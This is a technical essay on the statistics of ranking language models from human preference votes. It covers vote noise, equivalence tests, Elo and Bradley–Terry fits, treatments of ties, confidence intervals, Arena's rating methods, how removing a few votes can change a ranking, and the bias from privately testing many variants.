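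Repeated votes are also worth buying when each item needs a correct label, for example in a test set for reward models. If every vote has an independent flip rate of 16%, the majority of three is wrong with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 7%.

Five votes per item reduce the error to about 3%. A collector can get the same labels as from three votes with fewer votes by asking two people and adding a third only when they disagree, which takes 2.27 votes per item on average. But extra votes don't help on items where people choose at random, so the collector should first check how common those items are by getting four or more votes on a small sample.

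### Showing that two models are equal

Suppose a model wins 53% of 200 decisive votes against another model. The difference isn't statistically significant, but 200 votes are too few to show that the two models perform equally well. The 95% interval for the win rate runs from 46% to 60%, so the first model could be anywhere from 27 rating points behind to 70 ahead.

To show that two models are equivalent, a collector must first choose a margin, Δ, below which a difference wouldn't matter. The standard method is to run two one-sided tests, one to reject a lead of Δ or more for A and the other to reject the same lead for B. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. A margin of 50 points corresponds to a win rate of 57.1%, and the 200 votes would fail at that margin because their 90% interval reaches almost 59%.

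If the models are equal, 90% power requires about 2.71/Δ² decisive votes, or 530 for a margin of 50 points and 3,300 for a margin of 20. If one model really leads by half the margin, the number roughly triples. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a similar formula for comparing models on benchmarks, but it accounts for the chance of failing only one of the two tests. When the models are equal, its sample sizes give 60% power instead of the intended 80%.

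The margin should depend on the decision being made. For example, it could be the amount of quality a company would give up for a cheaper model. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justified a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale partly because annotators typically differed by more than that. This is a weak reason, because averages can reveal differences much smaller than the gaps between individual annotators, and those differences may still matter. Many claims have no margin. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

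An equivalence test can succeed even when an ordinary test finds a difference. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compared the two languages with a margin of 10 points. All 12 models passed the equivalence test, although four had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. Both findings are correct, but a 10-point margin is too wide for a reader who cares about a 4-point difference.

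*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to human votes to check whether a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI-written text, made answers worse. Three annotators judged each of 6,000 pairs of answers. A majority preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the ordinary one in 620, and the other 4,737 counted as ties. The 90% interval for the difference was −0.6 to +1.4 percentage points, well inside the chosen margin of 5. Arabic alone narrowly failed the test, with an interval that reached 5.2.

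The 5-point margin was more generous than it sounds because it applied to all pairs, including ties. Only 21% of the pairs had a winner, so a 5-point difference across all pairs would mean a 62 to 38 split among those, or about 84 rating points. Some of the ties were also doubtful. In 706 of them, the three annotators each chose a different option, so at least one preferred an answer. The data still support a stricter claim than the one tested. Among the pairs with a winner, the 90% interval for the watermarked answer's win rate is 48.6% to 53.2%, which would pass at a margin of about 25 rating points.

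Even a successful test shows only that the averages are close. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model differed in accuracy by 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 maths problems, but in 17.7% of cases one was right and the other wrong. Similarly, two chat models could each win half the votes because one is better at code and the other at writing. Someone who uses them only for code would still have good reason to prefer the first.

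## Turning votes into ratings and intervals

A win rate is enough to compare two models that voters have judged head to head. Ranking many models, some of which have never been paired, requires turning the votes into a rating for each model. Elo adjusts the two models' ratings after every vote, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit calculates all the ratings together from the full set of votes.

### Elo and the order of the votes

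After a vote between A and B, the Elo update is

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A).

S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and E_A is A's chance of winning according to the ratings before the vote. B's rating falls by as much as A's rises. The step size, K, limits how many points a rating can change after one vote.

Suppose models A and B both start with an Elo rating of 1,000 and each wins two of their four votes. With a K-factor of 32, A's final rating depends on the order of the votes.

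| A's rating | A wins the first two votes | B wins the first two votes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
| After vote 1 | 1,016.0 | 984.0 |
| After vote 2 | 1,030.5 | 969.5 |
| After vote 3 | 1,011.7 | 988.3 |
| After vote 4 | 994.7 | 1,005.3 |

Each model won two votes, but the one that won the last two finishes about 11 points ahead. By the third vote it was rated lower, and Elo awards more points for beating a higher-rated opponent.

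With K at 4, the same four votes leave a gap of only 0.2 points, but the ratings respond more slowly. A model that is 100 points better than its opponent needs about 60 votes to show half of that lead, compared with about 8 when K is 32. The ratings never settle if K stays fixed. If two equally good models keep meeting, the gap between their ratings varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 75 points when K is 32 and 26 points when K is 4. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call this both a benefit and a drawback in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, because ratings that never settle can follow a competitor whose strength changes. This is more useful for rating chess players than for rating language models with fixed weights.

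Elo and Bradley–Terry share the same formula for the chance of a win, p. Let y be 1 if A won and 0 if B did. The log-likelihood of one vote, which measures how well the scores predicted it, is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

The slope of a vote's log-likelihood with respect to A's score is y − p, the same difference that appears in the Elo update. Each Elo update is therefore one gradient step that slightly raises the likelihood of the latest vote. On the natural-log scale, the step size is K × ln 10 / 400, or about 0.18 when K is 32. Kovuru and Jannu derive this and use a K that falls from 48 for a new system towards 12 for one with many votes. Their arena shows voters Elo ratings because these change as soon as they vote, but its published ratings come from a full Bradley–Terry fit.

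In *Elo Uncovered* (2023), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues tested how much the order of votes affects Elo ratings, which many researchers were then using to rank language models. They simulated 1,000 votes between two models and shuffled them repeatedly. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the votes, but when the split was near 50%, a single ordering could put the weaker model ahead, especially with a large K. They recommended averaging the ratings over at least 100 orderings.

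Averaging over many orderings of the votes can still leave models in the wrong order. In one of Boubdir and colleagues' simulations, the probability that A beat B was 51%, and the probability that B beat C was 75%. With K at 1, B averaged 20 points above A over 100 orderings. With K at 16, A was 7 points above B, which is what a 51% win rate implies. A likely cause of the wrong order is that K was too small. B gained points directly from C, and the simulation ended before enough of those points had passed to A. Boubdir and colleagues instead treat the wrong order as a failure of transitivity, the principle that A should beat C if A beats B and B beats C, but the votes could not have contradicted that principle because A and C never met in the simulation.

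Arena had the same difficulties. LMSYS, which ran it at the time, first tried to find a K that kept the ratings stable while letting new models rise quickly. It then averaged Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. This steadied the ratings, but the confidence intervals were too wide because the spread across shuffles described the uncertainty of a single Elo run. A Bradley–Terry fit suited Arena better because LMSYS had every past vote and most of the models did not change. When LMSYS switched, it also gave separate ratings to two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously combined, and their ratings differed by 49 points.

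### Fitting all the votes at once

A Bradley–Terry fit finds the scores that maximise the log-likelihood summed over all votes, so the order of the votes makes no difference. At the maximum, every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

In this example, three models each meet the other two 100 times.

| Pair | Votes | Gap from those votes alone | Fitted gap | Fitted win rate |
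|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 35 | 48 | 56.9% |
| B against C | 60–40 | 70 | 84 | 61.9% |
| A against C | 70–30 | 147 | 132 | 68.1% |

With the average set to 1,000, the ratings are 1,060 for A, 1,012 for B and 928 for C. The fit predicts 56.9 + 68.1 = 125 wins for A, the same total as its actual 55 + 70 wins.

The votes against C also carry information about A and B. A leads C by 147 points and B leads C by 70, which suggests that A leads B by 77. The direct votes between A and B suggest a lead of 35. The fit gives more weight to the direct votes because they are more precise, and its estimate is 48. The 200 votes against C add about as much precision as 45 more votes between A and B would. Without the direct votes, the estimate would be 77 points with a standard error of 52, instead of 48 with a standard error of 29.

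Most logistic regression software uses natural logarithms, so its fitted scores have to be multiplied by 400/ln 10 to give ratings. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe multiplying the scores by 400, which is correct only for base-10 logarithms. With natural logarithms, that would turn A's 48-point lead into about 110 points.

The votes determine a solution only if a chain of wins leads from every model to every other, as Kovuru and Jannu explain. If a newcomer has won all five of its votes, a higher score always fits better, so its estimate goes to infinity. A common fix is to subtract a ridge penalty, (r/2) times the sum of the squared scores, from the log-likelihood. The newcomer's score is then finite, but it depends mostly on the penalty. If all five wins came against an opponent whose score is fixed at zero, the newcomer's lead would be about 1,150 points with r = 0.001 and 810 with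 r = 0.01. Kovuru and Jannu therefore withhold the fitted rating until a system has 30 votes. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes.

### What flipped votes do to the ratings

Suppose A leads B by 100 points and voters reverse 16% of their votes at random. A's win rate falls from 64.0% to 59.5%, and its estimated lead falls to about 67 points. More votes narrow the interval around that estimate but don't bring it closer to 100.

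Random flips preserve the order of the models if every pair is compared equally often. Bradley–Terry then ranks the models by their total wins, and the flips pull every total towards half of the model's comparisons in the same proportion. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that up to 30 random changes to 57,477 Arena votes barely affected the order, though a few deliberately chosen changes could affect it. A 16% flip rate would reverse far more than 30 votes, so the argument from win totals is stronger evidence that the order survives.

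An uneven schedule of matchups can change the ranking order even if the flip rate is the same everywhere, because flips shrink large rating gaps by a larger fraction than small ones. At a flip rate of 16%, a 100-point gap keeps 67% of its size, but a 400-point gap keeps only 55% (218 points). Suppose two equally good models, X and Y, never meet. X faces only a model 400 points above it, Y faces only a model 400 points below it, and those two opponents also face each other. With unlimited votes, the fit would place X about 157 points below Y. Real schedules are rarely this extreme, but models face different opponents in arenas that mostly pair similar models or retire old ones.

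Flip rates that vary can reverse the order in more ordinary conditions:

- **By pair.** A is 100 points better than C, B is 80 points better than C, and A and B never meet. If voters flip 25% of the votes between A and C but only 5% of those between B and C, the leads appear as 49 and 72 points. B then looks 23 points better than A.
- **By prompt.** A wins 70% of the votes on hard prompts and 40% on easy ones, and half the prompts are hard. A should win 55% overall. If voters flip 40% of their votes on hard prompts and 5% on easy ones, A wins only 47.5%, so a lead of 35 points becomes a deficit of 17.
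- **By voter.** The same reversal happens if the two halves are groups of people. Suppose programmers prefer A but vote carelessly, while everyone else prefers B and votes carefully. The programmers' preference then counts for less.

In all three cases, the order reverses even though voters are right more often than wrong. Some methods estimate each annotator's reliability, which can help with the last case. For the other two, whoever collects the votes needs to know which pairs or prompts produce the most errors.

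### What to do with ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties, so the analyst has to drop them, convert them or extend the model. LMSYS converted each tie into half a win for each model.

Two extensions, both described by Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, give ties a probability of their own. Write a = e^(s_A) and b = e^(s_B). In Davidson's model,

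P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab)) and P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)).

In the Rao–Kupper model,

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb) and P(B wins) = b / (νa + b),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The idea behind Rao–Kupper is that voters call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, ln ν. In both models the analyst estimates ν together with the scores.

The table shows A's estimated lead over B under each method, first with a moderate number of ties and then with a great many.

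| Method | 50 wins, 30 losses, 20 ties | 10 wins, 6 losses, 84 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 89 points | 89 points |
| Half a win each | 70 points | 14 points |
| Davidson | 89 points | 89 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 74 points | 48 points |

Davidson gives the same result as dropping the ties because this example has only two models. In a larger fit the two methods differ, because under Davidson frequent ties are evidence that two models are close. Both extensions predict fewer ties as the rating gap grows, but the tie rate falls faster under Rao–Kupper. With ν set to fit the first column, both predict ties in about 21% of votes between equal models. At a gap of 400 points, Davidson predicts 13% and Rao–Kupper 7%.

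How to treat ties should depend on what the rating is for. Counting them as half-wins suits someone who wants to predict a model's average result, with each tie worth half a point. If the aim is to know which model people choose when they have a preference, dropping ties is the better fit. In the second column, A wins 62.5% of the votes that aren't ties, but a user who switched from B to A would rarely notice a difference.

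Ameli and colleagues tested these statistical models on 1,374,996 Arena comparisons between 129 AI models, of which 20.4% were ties. With a single tie parameter ν for all pairs, the predicted tie rates were off by more than 10%. This is plausible, since ties on Arena depend on the prompt and the similarity of the answers as well as on the gap in ratings. Their own model lets ν vary by pair and reduced the error in fitting ties a hundredfold. But the version they feature uses 20 tie parameters per AI model, or 2,580 in total, to fit 3,455 pairs, so a close fit is unsurprising.

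The leading models kept stable positions in all 12 of the fits the researchers compared, while models lower down moved more. Across all 30 of their fits, the treatment of ties affected the ranking less than whether the statistical model allowed for correlations between competitors' performances. Counting ties as half-wins is probably good enough if only the order of the leading models matters, but anyone reporting gaps in points should state how ties were counted.

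### Confidence intervals

A bootstrap estimates how much the ratings would vary if the votes were collected again. The analyst draws votes at random from the data, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. The analyst then refits the ratings and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a model's ratings form its confidence interval.

The sandwich method gets a similar answer from a single fit. Its estimate of the scores' covariance is

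H⁻¹ (Σ u uᵀ) H⁻¹.

H measures how sharply the likelihood drops as the scores move away from their fitted values. The vector u is one vote's contribution to the gradient of the log-likelihood. Its entries are y − p for one model, p − y for its opponent and zero for the rest. If the Bradley–Terry formula is correct, the middle term is close to H and the expression reduces to H⁻¹. If the formula is wrong, the sandwich still gives the uncertainty of the best-fitting scores, though those scores may describe the models poorly. Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS compared the two methods in simulations and preferred the sandwich because its intervals were narrower in large samples.

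For two evenly matched models that meet only each other, the 95% interval for their rating gap after n votes is about ±681/√n points, or ±68 points after 100 votes and ±22 after 1,000.

The basic form of both methods assumes that votes are independent. Votes by the same person share that person's tastes, so the analyst should treat each voter as a unit. The bootstrap then draws voters instead of votes and includes all the votes of each voter drawn. The sandwich sums u over each voter's votes before multiplying. Kovuru and Jannu use this clustered sandwich and publish no interval unless there are more voters than scores to estimate. In their example with five systems and 211 votes, they would publish no interval if three people had cast all the votes.

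Allowing for repeat voters widens a large arena's intervals more when a small share of people cast many of the votes. Arena's users had cast an average of 2.7 votes each by January 2024. If everyone had cast about that many, and any two votes by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the intervals would be 4% wider. With the same correlation, they would be 49% wider if half the votes came from people who had cast 50 each and the rest from people who had voted once.

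Repeated prompts cause the same problem, because a popular riddle may favour the same model every time. On a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, the analyst should cluster by question. If both voters and prompts repeat, one approach is to add the covariance clustered by voter to the covariance clustered by prompt, then subtract the covariance clustered by voter-prompt pair.

### How Arena calculates its ratings now

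Arena filters votes before it calculates ratings. It excludes conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, which made up less than 4% of votes in July 2025. It also limits how often the most common 0.5% of prompts can count, which removed about 10% of votes. This reduces the dependence between votes caused by repeated prompts. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently, with little effect on the rankings.

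The company then fits a Bradley–Terry model with public code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which still carries the company's former name. The code can include features of the battle as well as the two models' scores:

log-odds that the left answer wins = s_left − s_right + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x describes something other than the models' strength, such as a difference in length, and the fit estimates its effect, β. Arena added two such terms for battles that begin as ordinary chats. The one for the left-hand advantage is an indicator for these battles. Both terms apply to the text, vision, search and document rankings.

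These chat battles also have no ties, because Arena discards the vote if the user skips it. If Arena still counts ties in its other battles as half-wins, the ranking now combines two treatments of ties. If the users who skip are those who would have called a tie, a model with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties against another would have a 60% win rate in ordinary battles but 62.5% in chat battles.

The fit also gives less weight to each vote on pairs of models that are compared often. Without weights, a pair with ten times as many votes would have ten times as much influence on the scores. This weighting makes the scores less precise. If A and B had been compared 1,000 times in the three-model example, with the same win rates, giving each pair equal weight would widen the interval for the gap between them from ±21 to ±35 points. Arena reported wider intervals when it introduced its current weights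 in July 2025.

Reweighting votes can correct for pairs of models that meet too often or too rarely, but it can't supply votes for pairs that never met, and a ranking of 427 models from several years includes many such pairs. Their results still depend on the Bradley–Terry formula being right. Reweighting also doesn't correct for biased voters. Arena's policy page of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, therefore goes too far when it says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site chooses which models meet.

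Since July 2025, Arena has computed its intervals with a closed-form sandwich formula instead of the bootstrap. It found that the two methods gave nearly the same intervals. Arena doesn't mention clustering by voter in its change logs, and the example LMArena published with the code uses only the two models' names and the winner, which isn't enough to group votes by person. The published intervals may therefore be somewhat too narrow. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of Arena's log, lists no further change to the fit of vote-based ratings up to 3 December 2026.

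### From intervals to ranks

Arena gives each model a raw rank, which is its position by rating, and a rank spread, which is based on the confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above that model's lower limit. Until November 2025, Arena showed only the best possible rank, which favored new models because their wide intervals overlap with those of more models above them.

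The table applies these rules to the ten leading models in the sample output published with LMArena's code, which comes from about 140,000 votes.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank spread among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118 to 1,131 | 1 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073 to 1,086 | 2 to 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 1,067 | 1,059 to 1,075 | 4 to 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,061 | 1,055 to 1,067 | 6 to 10 |

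LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are tied, even though their confidence intervals don't overlap. Their spreads overlap because several models in between could rank above or below either of them. A rank spread shows how uncertain one model's position is, but it is a poor way to compare two models.

Overlapping confidence intervals are not a good test either. The correct interval for the difference between two ratings is

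(R_A − R_B) ± 1.96 × √(v_A + v_B − 2c),

where v_A and v_B are the variances of the two ratings and c is their covariance. The intervals of o3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick overlap, but the difference between them is 12.2 ± 10.2 points if the covariance is close to zero, so o3 is probably ahead. When two ratings are equally precise and have no covariance, their intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is 41% larger than the correct test requires.

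The covariance matters most when there are few models. In the three-model example, A and B each have an interval of about ±33 points when the average rating is fixed at 1,000. If the analyst fixes C's rating instead, A's interval becomes ±59, B's becomes ±57 and C has none. Either way, A's lead over B is 48 ± 57 points, so 300 votes are too few to show which is better. Ignoring the covariance when the average is fixed would give ±47 for the lead, which is too narrow.

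Kovuru and Jannu mistakenly ignore the covariance between ratings when they calculate ranks, because they draw each rating separately from its own range. With only five systems, this makes the rank ranges too narrow, not too wide as they expect. They give the leading system a 97.3% chance of being first, but including the covariance would lower that to about 96%. An analyst who uses the bootstrap can avoid the problem by recording the difference between the two models' ratings in every refit.

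The formula for a difference applies to two models chosen before seeing the results. Someone who searches all 45 pairs among ten models for significant gaps will probably find some by chance. A simple correction is to replace 1.96 with 3.26, which keeps the chance of any false finding across the 45 pairs at or below 5%. Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS note that a formal ranking needs intervals that contain all the true scores at once, and published both these wider intervals and the ordinary ones. The gap between o3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant if the comparison was planned in advance but not if the pair was chosen after seeing the table.

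## Testing how easily a ranking changes

Besides calculating confidence intervals, an analyst can test a ranking by altering a few votes and checking whether the models stay in the same order. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a worst-case version of this test in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searching for the fewest votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They found that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough.

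### Finding the votes that matter most

Trying every combination of votes is impossible. There are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000, according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026). Huang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of each vote separately:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and rank the models.
2. Take the leader and the model closest behind it.
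3. For every vote, including those between other models, estimate how much its removal would change the gap between these two.
4. Remove the votes whose loss would shrink the gap most, up to a chosen limit.
5. Refit the model to the remaining votes. If the order hasn't changed, repeat from step 2 with the next closest rival.

The method tests the top five or top ten by comparing models inside the group with models outside it. A laptop can check 50,000 votes in under three minutes.

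Step 3 uses quantities from the sandwich formula for confidence intervals:

change in the gap when a vote is removed ≈ −cᵀ H⁻¹ u.

The vector c has a 1 for the leader, a −1 for its rival and zeros elsewhere. The vector u is the vote's contribution to the gradient, which is large when the result was surprising. H⁻¹ has large entries for models with few votes. Squaring the estimated change in the gap from removing each vote and summing over all votes gives the sandwich variance of the gap, so the removal check and the confidence interval come from the same numbers.

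Suppose a model has 2,000 votes and p(1 − p) averages 0.2 across them, where p is the predicted chance of a win. Its entry in H is then about 400. Removing a loss that had a 5% chance of happening raises the model's score by about 0.95/400, or 0.41 rating points. Removing a loss to an equally rated model raises it by 0.22 points. These changes are small compared with the rating's 95% interval of about ±17 points, and one or two votes can change the order only if two models have nearly equal ratings.

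The method's last step refits the ratings, so any change it reports in the ranking is real. The method can still miss smaller sets of votes that would change the ranking, because some votes have a large effect only when removed together. The counts below are therefore upper limits on the smallest number of removals needed.

| Data | Source of the results | Removals that changed first place | Share of the data |
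|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | visitors | 18 of about 10,500 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | visitors | 61 of 24,069 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

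Some lower positions in Chatbot Arena were even easier to change. Removing one vote changed the top ten, and removing a different one changed the top twenty. Changing the top three required removing 29 votes.

Removing the two Chatbot Arena votes must have moved GPT-4-0125-preview up from second place to first. Both votes were losses by that model, to the much weaker Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, and removing a model's losses can only raise its score. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports the reverse, that first place passed from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, as does part of the paper's appendix. Another passage in the appendix calls GPT-4-1106-preview the first-place model, which matches its position before the votes were removed.

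The confusion probably comes from an earlier version of the paper, which left out ties. In that version GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first, and Huang and colleagues had to remove nine of the 39,716 votes, all wins for it over GPT-4-1106-preview, to put it second. They later counted each tie as half a win for both models, as Chatbot Arena did, which seems to have put GPT-4-1106-preview first before they removed any votes.

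### Flipping and adding votes

In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the check to reversing votes and adding new ones. They allowed changes to at most 5% of the data.

| Data | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
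| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-Bench | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |

Flipping a vote between two closely matched models has about twice the effect of removing it, because flipping takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. In Chatbot Arena, the nine added votes changed which model ranked first even when the higher-rated of the two models won each vote.

The two studies found different numbers of removals for the same Chatbot Arena data, and neither explains why. The most likely explanation is that both searches are approximate and the second one missed a smaller set. It clearly did on WebDev Arena, where it needed 179 removals and Huang and colleagues needed 18. Small differences in how the researchers prepared the data could also matter when the lead is this small. Ties are not the reason, because both studies count them as half-wins. Whichever explanation is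 right, the second search's result of five doesn't rule out that removing two is enough.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the lower-rated of two neighbouring models had to move so far ahead that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. In the Chatbot Arena data, they tested the models in 22nd and 23rd place, whose order their selection rule picked as the easiest to overturn. Swapping the two models took two removals, but separating their intervals in the new order took 19. Because the test covered 22nd and 23rd place, it provides little evidence about first place.

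Across all the datasets, the stricter test took 13 times as many changes on average. That average matches the median of the ratios in the results, and the mean is about 24. Both the median and the mean leave out 13 cases in which the models swapped places but their intervals never separated within the 5% limit. Including those cases would raise the median above 20.

Removing a whole model changes the ranking much more. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every vote on the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data, 6.2% of the total, and 28 of the other 63 models changed rank, one of them by ten places. A site that deletes the votes on models it retires could therefore reorder the models that remain.

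### What a small count means

A ranking may seem unreliable if removing a tiny share of the votes can change it. In their slides, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from earlier work that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it.

This rule works badly for votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 504,000 of a million votes. Its lead is 8,000 wins, or eight standard errors, which is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Yet removing 8,000 of A's wins, or 0.8% of the votes, would erase the lead, so A would fail the test. If A instead won six votes out of ten, erasing its lead would require removing 20% of the votes. A would pass, although two equally good models often split ten votes that way.

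For two models, the share of votes an analyst must remove to erase the leader's lead equals the lead in wins divided by the number of votes. This share measures the size of the lead, not how certain it is. In an arena the share is smaller, because most votes don't involve either of the leading models. With 64 models, the average model takes part in about 3% of the votes. MT-Bench has only six models, so each takes part in about a third.

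That difference also weakens Huang and colleagues' explanation that MT-Bench was more robust because of its expert annotators and carefully written questions. The leader on MT-Bench was also further ahead. In the version without ties, it won 63% of its direct votes against the runner-up, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena. Robustness also varied widely among the sports, which have no annotators. Changing the ranking required removing nearly as large a share of results in tennis as in MT-Bench, but only a tiny share in basketball.

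Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the size of the lead matters. When they took GPT-4-1106-preview out of the Chatbot Arena data, changing first place required removing 38 votes instead of two. When they took out the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63. The voters and the kinds of prompts were the same throughout.

The two removed votes look like mistakes. In one, a user asked how to package Python classes so that others could install them, and preferred a brief answer from Vicuna-13B that broke off partway through. In the other, a student asked for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred a list of general AI projects. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and both times it rated GPT-4-0125-preview's answer clearly better. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that such voters may have misclicked, not paid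 attention or not known which answer was better.

However, these two apparent mistakes are weak evidence of how common mistakes are, because the method selects the most influential votes, and those are usually surprising results like these. GPT-4-1106-preview probably lost some equally surprising votes, and removing those too could put it back in front. Removing only one model's suspicious losses would bias the ranking in its favour, so anyone using the check to clean a dataset would need to apply the same standard to votes against every model.

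A confidence interval would already have shown that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied. Huang and colleagues reply that ranks based on intervals can change too, and in the Chatbot Arena data this took removing 29 votes, still only 0.05% of the total. But such ranks change whenever the end of one interval crosses the end of another, and in a long ranking some pair of models will nearly always be close to that point. A change from "tied" to "ahead" is also a smaller error than putting the wrong model first.

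A better argument for the check appears in the abstract of a keynote on the paper for ICML, a machine learning conference. A confidence interval assumes that the votes are a random sample, but the prompts people type into an arena are not a random sample of the tasks they will give a model later. A conclusion that depends on a handful of votes might not hold if the prompts differ even slightly from those tasks.

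This makes the check most useful for leads that are statistically significant. Suppose A wins 53% of 10,000 direct votes against B. The lead is six standard errors, and erasing it would take removing 600 of A's votes or flipping 300. Random mistakes are very unlikely to favor A by that much. But a single group of voters with an unusual habit might cast 300 votes, so the collector should check whether any group did. People can also vote deliberately to move a model in the ranking, and Huang and colleagues cite work in which a few hundred such votes changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

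### Random changes

Thirty random changes barely affected the order of the models in the Chatbot Arena data. Even the 30 most damaging flips that Oyarhoseini and colleagues found changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 model pairs. This lowered Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, from 1 to about 0.985.

Thirty votes are only 0.05% of that dataset, so this is a mild test. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, the leader kept first place in 77% of their runs.

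That percentage also gives a rough estimate of the leader's advantage. Removing a random 1% of the votes should typically shift the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. If only one rival was close, a leader that stays first 77% of the time must be ahead by about 0.07 standard errors. If two models were equally good, the gap between them would be larger 94% of the time, so the data contained almost no evidence about which of the two GPT-4 versions was better.

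*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, which Huang and colleagues also discuss, reports a test with more noise, in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved models by up to five places. Half of those random votes would match the originals by chance, so this is the same as flipping 5% of the votes. The replacement shrinks win-rate margins by 10% and adds some random error to every score.

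For a model that wins about half its votes, the added error is about 44% of the ordinary sampling error. Collecting a new set of votes would change the scores about three times as much as this added error does. A move of five places is therefore less serious than it sounds, particularly in the middle of a ranking, where a few points can separate several models. Five places is also the largest move rather than the typical one.

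### The best of several noisy scores

Chance error becomes a bias when someone picks the highest of several scores. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model on an arena, and each score has a 95% interval of ±18 points. The standard error is 18/1.96, or about 9.2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will look about 14 points better than it is, on average. If the developer publishes only that variant, readers can't tell from the score and its interval that the score is probably too high.

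| Equal variants tested | Expected overestimate with intervals of ±18 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points |
| 5 | 11 points |
| 10 | 14 points |
| 20 | 17 points |
| 50 | 21 points |

The same thing happens in a ranking without any private testing. If ten leading models were equally good and each had an interval of ±5 points, the one in first place would appear about 4 points better than it is.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, argued that private testing distorted Chatbot Arena's ranking. According to The Decoder, it accused the site of favouring large companies such as Meta and Google, partly by letting them test many variants privately and list only the best. Their models also received far more votes than those of smaller companies.

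LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that large companies submitted more models because they made more. It added that Cohere, a smaller AI company, had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Equal access makes the process fairer, but a developer that tests more variants still benefits more from luck.

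The two sides disagreed most about how much a developer could gain from private testing. Arena says the paper claims a gain of more than 100 points, a number Arena says came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between scores. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Arena's estimate of 11 points is much closer to what the formulas predict. Against well-measured opponents of equal strength, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6.3 points. If each of 50 equal variants received that many votes, the highest-scoring one would look about 14 points better than it is. Luck alone would add 100 points only if each variant had about 60 votes. Still, 11 points would matter near the top of a ranking, where the gap between first and second place can be smaller.

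A second dispute concerned developers who submit the same model more than once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* pointed to one model that received scores of 1,069 and 1,054. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, at ±27 points for the first score and roughly ±20 for the second. The proper test, which uses the interval on the difference between the scores, supports Arena, because the difference is 15 points with an interval of about ±34. But with scores this imprecise, a developer who submitted the same model twice and kept the higher score would gain about 7 points on average.

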